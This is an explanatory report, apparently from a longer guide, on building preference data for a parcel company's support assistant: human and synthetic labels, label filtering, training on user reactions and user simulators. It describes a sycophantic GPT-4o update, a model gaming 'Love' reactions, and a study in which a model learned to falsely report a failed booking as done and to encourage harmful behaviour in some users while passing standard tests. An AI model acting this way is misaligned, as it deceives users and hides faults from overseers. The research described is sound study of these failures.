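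Synthetic data also stopped helping early. As spending rose from $400 to $1,000, Olmo's win rate on dialogue fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. One small model had written every example and one judge had labelled them all, so additional pairs probably contained little new information. A stronger generator or a mixture of generators might allow further gains.

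### Weighing the result

The study compares two ways of making a dataset that differ in more than the source of the labels. The human annotators chose between TL;DR summaries from 2020, while the synthetic summaries came from a 2024 model. SFT on the chosen summaries would give the newer dataset an advantage even if both sets of labels were perfect. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most in DPO, which suggests that the newer dataset would have an advantage there too.

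The summaries provide some evidence for this explanation. Synthetic data produced most of its improvement by $100, or about 5,200 pairs, and 10,000 human pairs didn't match its best result. Price can't explain a gap that remains when the human dataset is larger. Since Lee and colleagues found human and AI labels equally good on the same summaries, the answers are a likelier cause than the labels.

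The judge's instructions may have widened the gap. The judge was told to prefer shorter, cleaner summaries over ones that repeated themselves or ran longer than the original post, and to consider coverage and accuracy only when neither summary had these faults. Models trained on human pairs wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic pairs.

Starting from base models also puts small human datasets at a disadvantage, because the model has to learn both how to behave like an assistant and which answers people prefer from a few hundred pairs. The parcel company would more likely start with a model that has already been through SFT, and for that model 307 well-chosen human labels might be more useful. The models were also all small, and Banerjee and colleagues caution that larger ones may respond differently.

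The cost of human data is uncertain. Repeating the analysis with prices from $1.00 to $1.60 barely changed the result, but HelpSteer3's examples average 1,052 tokens, compared with 180 for Anthropic HH, and longer conversations take longer to judge. At $10, which Lambert gives as a high price, the 10,000 pairs would cost $100,000. In the typical smaller contract Lambert describes, worth about $500,000, the first weekly batches often have quality problems, so buyers also pay for labels they throw away. Vendors favour large customers, so an order for 307 labels may be hard to place at any price. Including these costs makes synthetic data look better than it does in the study.

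The paper's comparison between Anthropic HH and HelpSteer3 is doubtful. According to the main text, models trained on Anthropic HH did worse, as mentioned earlier. But according to an appendix, the researchers used Anthropic HH only for testing and as a template for the synthetic dialogues. These statements contradict each other, so the result is weak evidence that training on data resembling the test doesn't guarantee a good score. The comparison between HelpSteer3 and synthetic data doesn't depend on this result.

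### Why Reddit votes made models worse

Models trained on a third human source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), did worse than their untrained baseline in all three families, even though SHP's prompts, answers and judgements all come from people. SHP contains pairs of Reddit comments on the same post. The later comment counts as preferred if it has the higher score, because it had less time to collect votes.

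Banerjee and colleagues had tried to clean the data. They used only four question-and-answer forums, such as AskEngineers and AskBaking, took one pair from each post, and required the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score. The problem persisted, and they concluded that it probably lies in the preferences themselves. A comment can collect votes because it is funny, appears near the top of the page or suits the community. They also point out that forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies, and that SFT on them moves the model towards a style the judge doesn't reward.

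Two other experiments suggest that the poor results came more from the comments than from the votes. Lee and colleagues also tried SHP, with both human and AI labels. After they corrected for length, neither kind produced a meaningful improvement over SFT, so better labels did not make the data useful. Ivison and colleagues trained on 500,000 pairs from SHP's successor, but they used only DPO, on a model that was already an assistant. Its average score rose only from 56.8 to 56.9, as a gain in truthfulness offset a loss in coding.

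SFT on the comments is therefore the most likely cause of the drop. This would also match Geng and colleagues' finding that imitating weak answers can harm a model even when learning from comparisons between them does not. If the parcel company has an old customer forum, it should be wary of using the most popular posts as model answers. A post like "same here, third time this month" may come from a real customer with a real parcel and get many votes, but it would be a bad reply from a support assistant.

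### Mixing human and synthetic pairs

Banerjee and colleagues found that combining synthetic pairs with human ones nearly always gave a worse average result than using the better source alone. They had a budget of $13,000 and spent 95% to 99% of it on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that the 95% split bought about 9,500 human dialogues and 64,000 synthetic ones. With mixed data, Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52% and 56%, lower than with either source alone. Lee and colleagues likewise found that adding AI labels to human labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

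Mixing can also improve a reward model without improving the assistant trained with it. Ivison and colleagues combined several of their best datasets to train a 13-billion-parameter reward model. It scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, while one trained on UltraFeedback alone scored 61.0. But after reinforcement learning, the assistant's average score was 61.6 with the mixed-data reward model and 62.2 with the UltraFeedback one.

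These experiments pooled whole datasets, so they don't rule out using human labels where they would make the most difference, as in the later work Lambert describes. The parcel company could have its staff label the pairs on which the judge's votes were split. But a biased judge may be consistently wrong, so the staff should also label some randomly chosen pairs.

### Filtering the labels

The company can remove the worst labels instead of buying more. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five popular DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and the Tülu 3 pairs, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of cases. That share was higher in the fifth, which contains only programming tasks, where faults are easier to spot.

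A label that disagrees with the reward model may still be right, because reward models make mistakes too. Suppose the labels are right 85% of the time, the reward model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The labels and the model will agree on 78% of pairs. Keeping only those pairs cuts the share of wrong labels from 15% to about 2%.

The filter also removes good data, since nearly four in ten of the discarded pairs had correct labels. It doesn't correct a bias that the labels and the reward model share. If both are biased towards long answers, the filter will keep pairs in which the longer answer won undeservedly, because the reward model's preference matches the label.

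Djuhera and colleagues used this check to build a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five datasets. They kept a pair only if the reward model agreed with its label and scored the chosen answer reasonably high, and another language model rated the prompt "good" or "excellent". They also removed duplicates and very easy prompts. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in the Tülu 3 data, the best of the five.

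Llama 3.1 8B scored only slightly higher after training on the first version than on the Tülu 3 pairs, averaging 54.2 over 14 benchmarks instead of 54.0, and it became worse at programming and following instructions. The filters had removed too many requests for information and too many reasoning problems. Djuhera and colleagues added back 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, then 3,000 pairs of the missing kinds whose prompts had been rated only "average", and Llama's average rose to 56.0. The final dataset gave all eight models they tested their highest average, including six that had gone through different SFT.

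The last 3,000 pairs raised Llama's average by 0.7 points, a surprisingly large effect for less than 2% of the data, so the experiment is worth repeating. Even so, the result is a reason not to filter prompts too strictly. Low ratings often went to prompts that lacked context or left the user's intention unclear, and many real requests do both. Filtering by these ratings would probably delete "still nothing??" and keep the graduates' tidy questions. The parcel company can avoid this by checking the quality of the labels and answers while keeping the badly written prompts its customers send.

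## Learning from the reactions of real users

Once the parcel company's assistant is in use, its logs are about as realistic as data can be. Real customers write the messages, the assistant answers, and many customers react to the answers. But these reactions aren't careful judgements of which answer is better. The company has to turn them into a training signal, and the result depends heavily on which reactions it uses.

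### What people write after an answer

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the messages that users wrote in WildChat's multi-turn conversations.

| Type of user message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
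| Positive feedback | 1.25% |

Attempts with feedback make up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn. This is probably because people who got what they wanted have already left, which would also explain why praise is so rare. But people also leave when they give up, and a log doesn't show why a user stopped replying.

The category of attempts with feedback is broad. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it. The first answer may have been good, so the 26.51% isn't the share of messages in which users report a mistake.

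### Rewriting an answer after a correction

Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel, gets general advice about delays, and replies "I mean MY parcel, can you look it up". Jin and colleagues ask a language model to revise the answer in light of the user's reply. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. DPO then trains the assistant to give the better answer in its first reply. During training, the assistant also sees a short summary of the user's preferences, drawn from that person's other conversations.

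Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct this way on conversations from 1,268 users. To avoid training on OpenAI's outputs, they replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama. The answers in the training pairs were therefore not the ones users had reacted to. For example, a complaint about missing statistics might follow an answer full of statistics.

The most informative baseline used the same procedure, except that the model wrote a new answer without seeing the old one or the user's feedback. Jin and colleagues also tried a method in which Llama wrote 64 answers to a request and a reward model picked the best and worst. The reward model saw either the summary of the user's preferences or only the conversation. The first column of scores in the table is the win rate against ChatGPT's original replies in held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users, as judged by OpenAI's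 o3.

| Training | Held-out WildChat | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers, without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Answers rewritten with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Best and worst of 64, generic reward | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Best and worst of 64, reward based on the user | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Rewriting with users' feedback raised the win rate on WildChat by 19.5 points, but the baseline without feedback gained 13.8 points. On the two standard benchmarks, the feedback added about a point or less. It seems to help mainly with conversations like the ones it came from, which are the ones that matter to the parcel company. Ten people who compared answers preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback.

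Filtering mattered far more than the feedback did. In a separate set of comparisons, the rewriting method gained 23.4 points on WildChat and 17.7 on the standard benchmarks with filtering, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. One filter kept a rewrite only if a reward model scored it at least as high as the original. Another dropped pairs whose rejected answer was short, on the theory that short answers often follow unclear prompts. The parcel company shouldn't use the second filter, because the right reply to "still nothing??" is a short question.

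Jin and colleagues found no public record of real users correcting difficult reasoning, so they simulated users who pointed out the first wrong step in 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems, without giving the right answer. Training on the revised solutions raised Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. This test had no baseline without the corrections, so some of the gain may again come from practice on the problems.

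### Using complaints to pick the rejected answer

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses users' dissatisfaction more directly. It starts from WildFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 labelled users' reactions in WildChat as satisfied, dissatisfied or neither. About 12% of its 88,920 conversations contain dissatisfaction and 5% contain satisfaction. An answer that a user disliked becomes the rejected answer. The model being trained writes a new answer to the same request, and this becomes the chosen answer, with no judge checking that it is better. After each round of DPO, the updated model writes new chosen answers for the next round.

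Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained both with DPO on 491 pairs, each containing an answer the user disliked and a later revision that satisfied the user. For the main training, they then used either about 4,000 or 11,000 disliked answers.

The researchers compared DRIFT with two earlier methods, SPIN and iterative DPO. SPIN does roughly the reverse of DRIFT, treating an answer that satisfied a user as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. In iterative DPO, the model writes both answers, and on WildFeedback it is given the user's complaint only when writing the chosen one. The researchers also ran all three methods on UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4's scores instead of users' reactions. The table gives each method's best WildBench score over two rounds.

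| Method | 7B, WildFeedback | 7B, UltraFeedback | 14B, WildFeedback | 14B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7 | 48.7 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| SPIN | 42.9 | 35.1 | 47.2 | 37.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | 48.8 | 56.6 | 54.8 |
| DRIFT | 51.7 | 50.9 | 58.4 | 59.3 |

DRIFT did best in every column, but training on real dissatisfaction had no consistent advantage over training on GPT-4's scores. It was ahead by 0.8 points for the smaller model and behind by 0.9 for the larger one. If anything, WildBench should have favoured WildFeedback, since both come from WildChat.

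The complaints themselves also added little. When the 7B model wrote its chosen answers without seeing them, its best score fell only from 51.7 to 51.0. Using 4,000 disliked answers worked almost as well as using 11,000.

Much of DRIFT's gain may arise simply because it often teaches a model to prefer its own answers to those of a weaker model. The answers in WildFeedback came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores only 30.0 on WildBench, well below the untrained 7B model. Training a model to prefer its own answers to a weaker model's also helped slightly in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Scores fell with SPIN, which often teaches the opposite preference. Wang and colleagues could have tested this explanation by using answers that had *satisfied* users as the rejected ones. If that had worked as well, the gain would not have depended on users' dissatisfaction.

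Some of the improvement on AlpacaEval also came from longer responses. The 14B model's ordinary win rate rose from 36.7% to 48.8% after one round on the smaller dataset, while its length-controlled win rate rose only from 43.6% to 45.4%.

### Learning from the next message, word by word

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a second answer altogether. Their method, a form of self-distillation, uses the same model as both teacher and student. The student has seen only the conversation so far. The teacher has also seen the user's next message, with an instruction to let it guide the answer. Neither writes anything new during training on logs. The researchers take the answer already in the log and calculate how likely each version of the model was to write each token of it:

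$$A_i = \log \frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

Here $t_i$ is the teacher's probability for the $i$-th token of the answer, and $s_i$ is the student's probability for the same token. Both depend on the answer's earlier tokens. Training makes a token more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative.

Suppose the parcel assistant wrote "It will arrive tomorrow", and the customer replied "how do you know, I never gave you the tracking number". If the probability of "tomorrow" is 30% without the reply and 3% with it, $A_i$ is $\log 0.1$, or −2.3, and the assistant becomes less likely to promise a date. If the customer had instead asked about opening hours, the two probabilities would have been about the same and the model would have learned almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw this pattern in individual conversations.

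They trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, in which users replied to an answer about 50,000 times. The conversations were real, but WildFeedback's creators had selected them for signs of feedback, so the researchers also trained Qwen3 8B on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The table shows scores before and after training. The Arena-Hard column covers mathematics and programming, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

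| Model and data | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
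| Qwen3 8B, random WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

With the selected conversations, three of the four models lost nothing on these tests, and Qwen3 4B lost 1.2 points on hard prompts. Most of the gains are small. A win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and only Qwen3 4B gained more than that. Random conversations helped less than selected ones but did little harm.

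When Kleine Buening and colleagues used the same logs for ordinary SFT, the model got worse. After Qwen3 4B was trained to imitate the answers in WildFeedback, its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 58.1% to 51.2%. Real conversations can therefore contain useful reactions to answers that aren't worth copying.

The parcel company has an advantage over all three research teams because its logs contain both its own assistant's answers and customers' reactions to those answers. Jin and colleagues had answers from the model they were training, but the reactions they had were to other answers. The other two teams had reactions to the answers they used, but those answers came from older models. The published results may therefore understate what the company could gain.

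### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Approval is easier to collect than corrections, since a thumbs-up needs no interpretation. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

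In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. According to its fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so we can't say how much of the failure the ratings caused.

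OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. People also seemed to like the model in a trial with a small number of users. That trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings used to train the update, so a bias in those ratings would have raised the score instead of exposing the problem. The same is true when an LLM judge is used both to train and to test a model.

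### Measuring the cost of approval

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a similar experiment at Meta, which used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can add to messages from the company's chatbot. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to tune Llama 3 70B. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied the weight for Love. Then they randomly assigned real users to the resulting models, with at least a million prompts for each.

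| Weight for Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The model trained with the highest weight learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. Both models trained on Love also ended their answers with a question about half as often. This would be a problem for the parcel company's assistant, which often needs to ask for a tracking number.

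The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. It was largest in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so it doesn't measure whether users themselves found the answers less useful. The experiment does show that a model can earn more approval from real users while doing worse by a standard its developers also care about.

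### Learning to deceive

More serious problems can appear when an answer pleases users before they can find out it was wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on approval from simulated users, using a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. In one of their four settings, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error. The simulated users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through.

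In a therapy-like setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and rewarded the model for giving it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues designed these simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people do. But in the booking case, ordinary users could also reward a bad answer. If the parcel assistant writes "I've moved your delivery to Friday" when the change has failed, almost any customer might click thumbs-up on Wednesday, before finding out that it failed.

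Two remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but could improve scores on the standard tests, which makes the problem harder to notice. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to remove.

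### Which reactions to trust

A correction is usually better evidence than approval because it refers to something specific. If a customer writes "that's the wrong depot", the company can check which depot is right. A thumbs-up doesn't show what was good about an answer, and the customer may have clicked it before knowing whether the answer was true.

Corrections can be wrong too. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a user asks for "a 2000 word essay" and later complains, "i said 2000 + word". A customer may also insist that the company promised a refund when it didn't. A rewrite that accepts the claim would teach the assistant to give in, and so would self-distillation if the teacher model accepts it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model. The main benchmarks in the three papers on corrections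 don't test whether a model keeps a correct answer when a user wrongly disputes it. Wang and colleagues found no increase in toxic answers or successful attacks, but Williams and colleagues' results suggest that such tests can fail to detect a model that has learned to please users.

The company can check corrections against its own records before training on them, which filters them better than a general reward model would. To collect approval, it could wait until after the delivery date and then ask customers whether the answer was right. OpenAI likewise planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues caution that distant outcomes, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, are harder to predict from individual answers, but a parcel company at least knows which parcel each conversation was about.

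How the company combines approval with other rewards also matters. Suppose it adds the scores together, with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for approval. A cheerful false promise that gains 3 points of approval and loses 1 point of helpfulness changes the total by

$$0.3 \times 3 - 0.7 \times 1 = +0.2$$

so training favours it. With a weight of 0.1 for approval, the change would be −0.4. Lowering the weight helps in this case, but a large enough gain in approval could still outweigh a loss of accuracy. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is already high. For the parcel company, that would mean using approval to choose between correct answers and never to excuse a false one. They left this for future work, so it is a sensible design without direct evidence behind it.

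### Missing users and consent

Logs are realistic only for the people who appear in them. Customers who phoned instead, or who tried the assistant once and gave up, contribute no corrections. Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't use about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations available to them because the user never sent a second message. Jin and colleagues also removed prompts that weren't in English, people with fewer than three conversations, and people who gave no meaningful feedback. Those filters would probably exclude most customers of a parcel company.

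This could matter for quality as well as fairness. Jin and colleagues' model did worse when they trained it on the same amount of data from 10 users instead of 1,268. The parcel company's staff could review a random sample of conversations that ended after one answer, to find mistakes that nobody complained about.

Using customers' messages for training also raises the question of consent. A person who writes "no, it's going to my mother's, she's just out of hospital" wants a parcel redirected and may not expect the message to become training data. Removing names and addresses wouldn't remove the detail about the mother's hospital stay. Summaries of a user's preferences are more intrusive, because they combine many conversations into a profile of one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and oversight in the use of such data, but don't propose a procedure. If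 the company asks for permission, as it should, the customers who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would make its training data somewhat less representative.

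## Training against simulated users

Logs, however well filtered, don't show how customers would reply to a new assistant, because they record only replies to the old one. Suppose a customer wrote "still nothing??", the old assistant promised delivery tomorrow, and the customer said thanks. If the new assistant asks for the tracking number instead, the log doesn't show what the customer would have typed next. The parcel company could collect real replies by releasing the new assistant, but customers would then have to deal with a half-trained model. A user simulator can supply the missing reply instead.

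In a typical set-up, the simulator gets a goal, such as finding out why a parcel is late, and writes the first message. The assistant can't see the goal and has to work it out from the conversation. The two take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a limit. An LLM judge then scores the conversation, or a program checks the outcome, and the result becomes the reward for reinforcement learning.

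### How the simulator limits what the assistant learns

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, write the probability of a whole conversation as a product over its turns:

$$P = \prod_{t} P_U(u_{t+1} \mid c_t)\; P_A(a_{t+1} \mid c_t, u_{t+1})$$

Here $c_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, $u_{t+1}$ is the user's next message and $a_{t+1}$ is the assistant's answer. Training changes only the assistant's part, $P_A$, but the simulator's part, $P_U$, affects how often each situation comes up. If 30% of real customers ignore a request for their tracking number and only 1% of simulated ones do, the assistant will train on that situation in about 10 of every 1,000 conversations instead of 300.

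An unrealistic reply also affects everything that follows it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, worked out how far this can mislead a developer. Let $\delta$ be the average distance between the real user's probabilities for the next message and the simulator's, with 0 meaning that they are identical. If $\delta$ is the same at every turn of an $H$-turn conversation, the assistant's total reward with real users differs from its total reward with the simulator by at most

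$$R_{\max}\,\delta\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one turn. The limit is $15 R_{\max}\delta$ for five turns and $55 R_{\max}\delta$ for ten. Ten turns also offer twice as much reward, so the limit per turn rises less steeply, from 3 to 5.5 times $R_{\max}\delta$. This is a worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller.

Training on fixed logs has a similar limit, because the new assistant's answers drift from the recorded ones. The company therefore has to choose between logs of real customers replying to another assistant and simulated customers replying to its own.

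### An experiment that varied only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether training against a more realistic simulator produces an assistant that real people prefer. They built four simulators from the same model, Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct. The simplest was prompted to role-play a user with a given goal. Another did the same but started each conversation with a real first message from WildChat. A third added personas, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the model on the user messages in about 269,000 WildChat conversations, so it learned to write what a person would type next.

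They then trained a copy of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with each simulator, in conversations of up to five turns. Two LLM judges, which could see the user's goal, scored each conversation as a whole. The starting assistant, the judges, their instructions and the training algorithm were the same for every simulator.

In the user study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement for at least five turns. Each person saw answers from two of three assistants side by side, picked the better answer and continued the conversation from it. One assistant was untrained, one was trained with the simplest role-playing simulator, and one was trained with the fine-tuned simulator.

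| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People noticed no clear benefit from training with the role-playing simulator, though the interval does not rule out a small one. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a clear but modest improvement, since people still preferred the untrained assistant's answer about four times in ten. Those who preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator often called it natural and attentive to context. It tended to lose when people wanted a short answer.

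### Which kinds of realism helped

Suh and colleagues also tested all four trained assistants on WildBench, with three LLM judges that they had not used in training. The table shows the share of checklist items each assistant satisfied and its win rate against the untrained assistant. The margin of error for each win rate is about 2.7 points.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate against untrained |
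|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real first messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real first messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the simplest simulator and the fine-tuned one. Conversations with the fine-tuned simulator also started with real messages, so the two assistants that people compared in the user study had trained on different first messages as well as different later replies. People never tried the assistants trained with the better role-playing simulators. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won 58.5% of comparisons with the one trained with personas.

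WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned simulator, since both are based on WildChat, although Suh and colleagues kept the test conversations out of the training data. The team also trained only one assistant of this size with each simulator, so the margins of error don't account for chance differences between training runs. But the four simulators ranked in the same order when the team repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the ranking.

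The advantage over the simplest simulator was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-play (11.8) and editing (10.2). The difference was not significant in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. Training with a realistic simulator might help the parcel assistant cope with vague messages, but it probably won't improve how well the assistant calculates customs charges.

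Increasing the simulator's size improved the trained assistants more clearly when the simulator was fine-tuned than when it role-played personas. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of checklist items. For role-playing, Suh and colleagues switched to the newer Qwen3 models, and the assistants satisfied 57.5% of items with the 14-billion-parameter simulator and 59.2% with the 32-billion-parameter one. They conclude that a larger role-playing model brings no significant gain. But in a direct comparison, the assistant trained with the larger Qwen3 model beat the one trained with the smaller model 53.3% of the time (±2.7 points), so there may be a small benefit.

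### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

An assistant can learn to please one simulator without becoming more useful. Suh and colleagues checked for this by pairing each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. The scores in the table come from LLM judges and run from 0 to 100. The last column uses a new simulator, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations.

| Simulator used in training | Tested with simplest role-playing simulator | Tested with new fine-tuned simulator |
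|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-playing, personas | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 88.7 | 82.8 |

Training with the simplest simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points when the same simulator tested it, but people couldn't tell this assistant from the untrained one. When the new fine-tuned simulator tested them, this assistant scored almost 10 points lower than the one trained with the original fine-tuned simulator. Testing with a simulator not used in training is therefore an easy way to check for misleading gains, although the new simulator resembled the original fine-tuned one and so may have favoured the assistant trained with it.

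### Real logs without a simulator

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on real logs alone. They cut WildChat conversations off just before one of the chatbot's turns, had the assistant write the next answer, and used the same judges to score it. This assistant satisfied 61.0% of WildBench's checklist items, compared with 61.5% for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and won 49.3% (±2.8 points) of the direct comparisons between the two. It beat all the assistants trained with the original role-playing simulators.

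WildBench suits an assistant trained this way because it also scores one answer to a fixed conversation. It can't reward a clarifying question that helps only two turns later. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher with all five test simulators, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. No one tested these two assistants against each other with people. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from real users' messages, with simulation adding only a little. If the parcel company already has many logs, it should try training on them directly before it builds a simulator.

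Naous and colleagues found a smaller difference between simulators. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the assistant, using simulators of 4 billion parameters and starting every conversation with a real first message. The assistant satisfied 28.8% of WildBench's checklist items before training, 39.8% after training with a role-playing simulator and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one. The 0.8-point difference between the simulators could be chance. Suh and colleagues found a gap of 5.1 points in the corresponding comparison, with the same starting assistant. The fine-tuned simulator may have been too small to show its advantage, but the experiment also shows that role-playing simulators can be useful.

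Naous and colleagues also trained a simulator to rate each answer privately before replying to it. When these ratings replaced a separate judge's as the reward, the assistant reached 41.4% and training took less than half the computation.

Training with simulated users can also help real people in other tasks. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant trained this way learned to ask better questions about incomplete requests. When people used it, the resulting descriptions moved 0.035 closer to a reference description on a similarity scale, compared with 0.011 for the untrained assistant. People answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one.

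### Measuring how closely simulators resemble people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly measured the realism of simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which a language model normally plays an airline or retail customer and an agent handles the customer's requests by looking up and changing records. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

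They combined the results into the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four scores compare behaviour: style, how users give information, how they handle uncertainty and ask questions, and how they react when things go wrong. Another measures how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with people, for tasks of similar difficulty. The last compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's ratings. For each measure of behaviour, with a value of $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

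$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite words such as "please", compared with 15.3% of people's. That gives a score of 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Most simulators were too cooperative. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0%. When asked for details in one task, a person gave just a name and a ZIP code, while GPT-4o gave the same facts in full sentences and thanked the agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators.

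Asking a simulator to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, it became less polite, as intended. But it also expressed uncertainty too often, and its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Why a low-scoring simulator may still be useful

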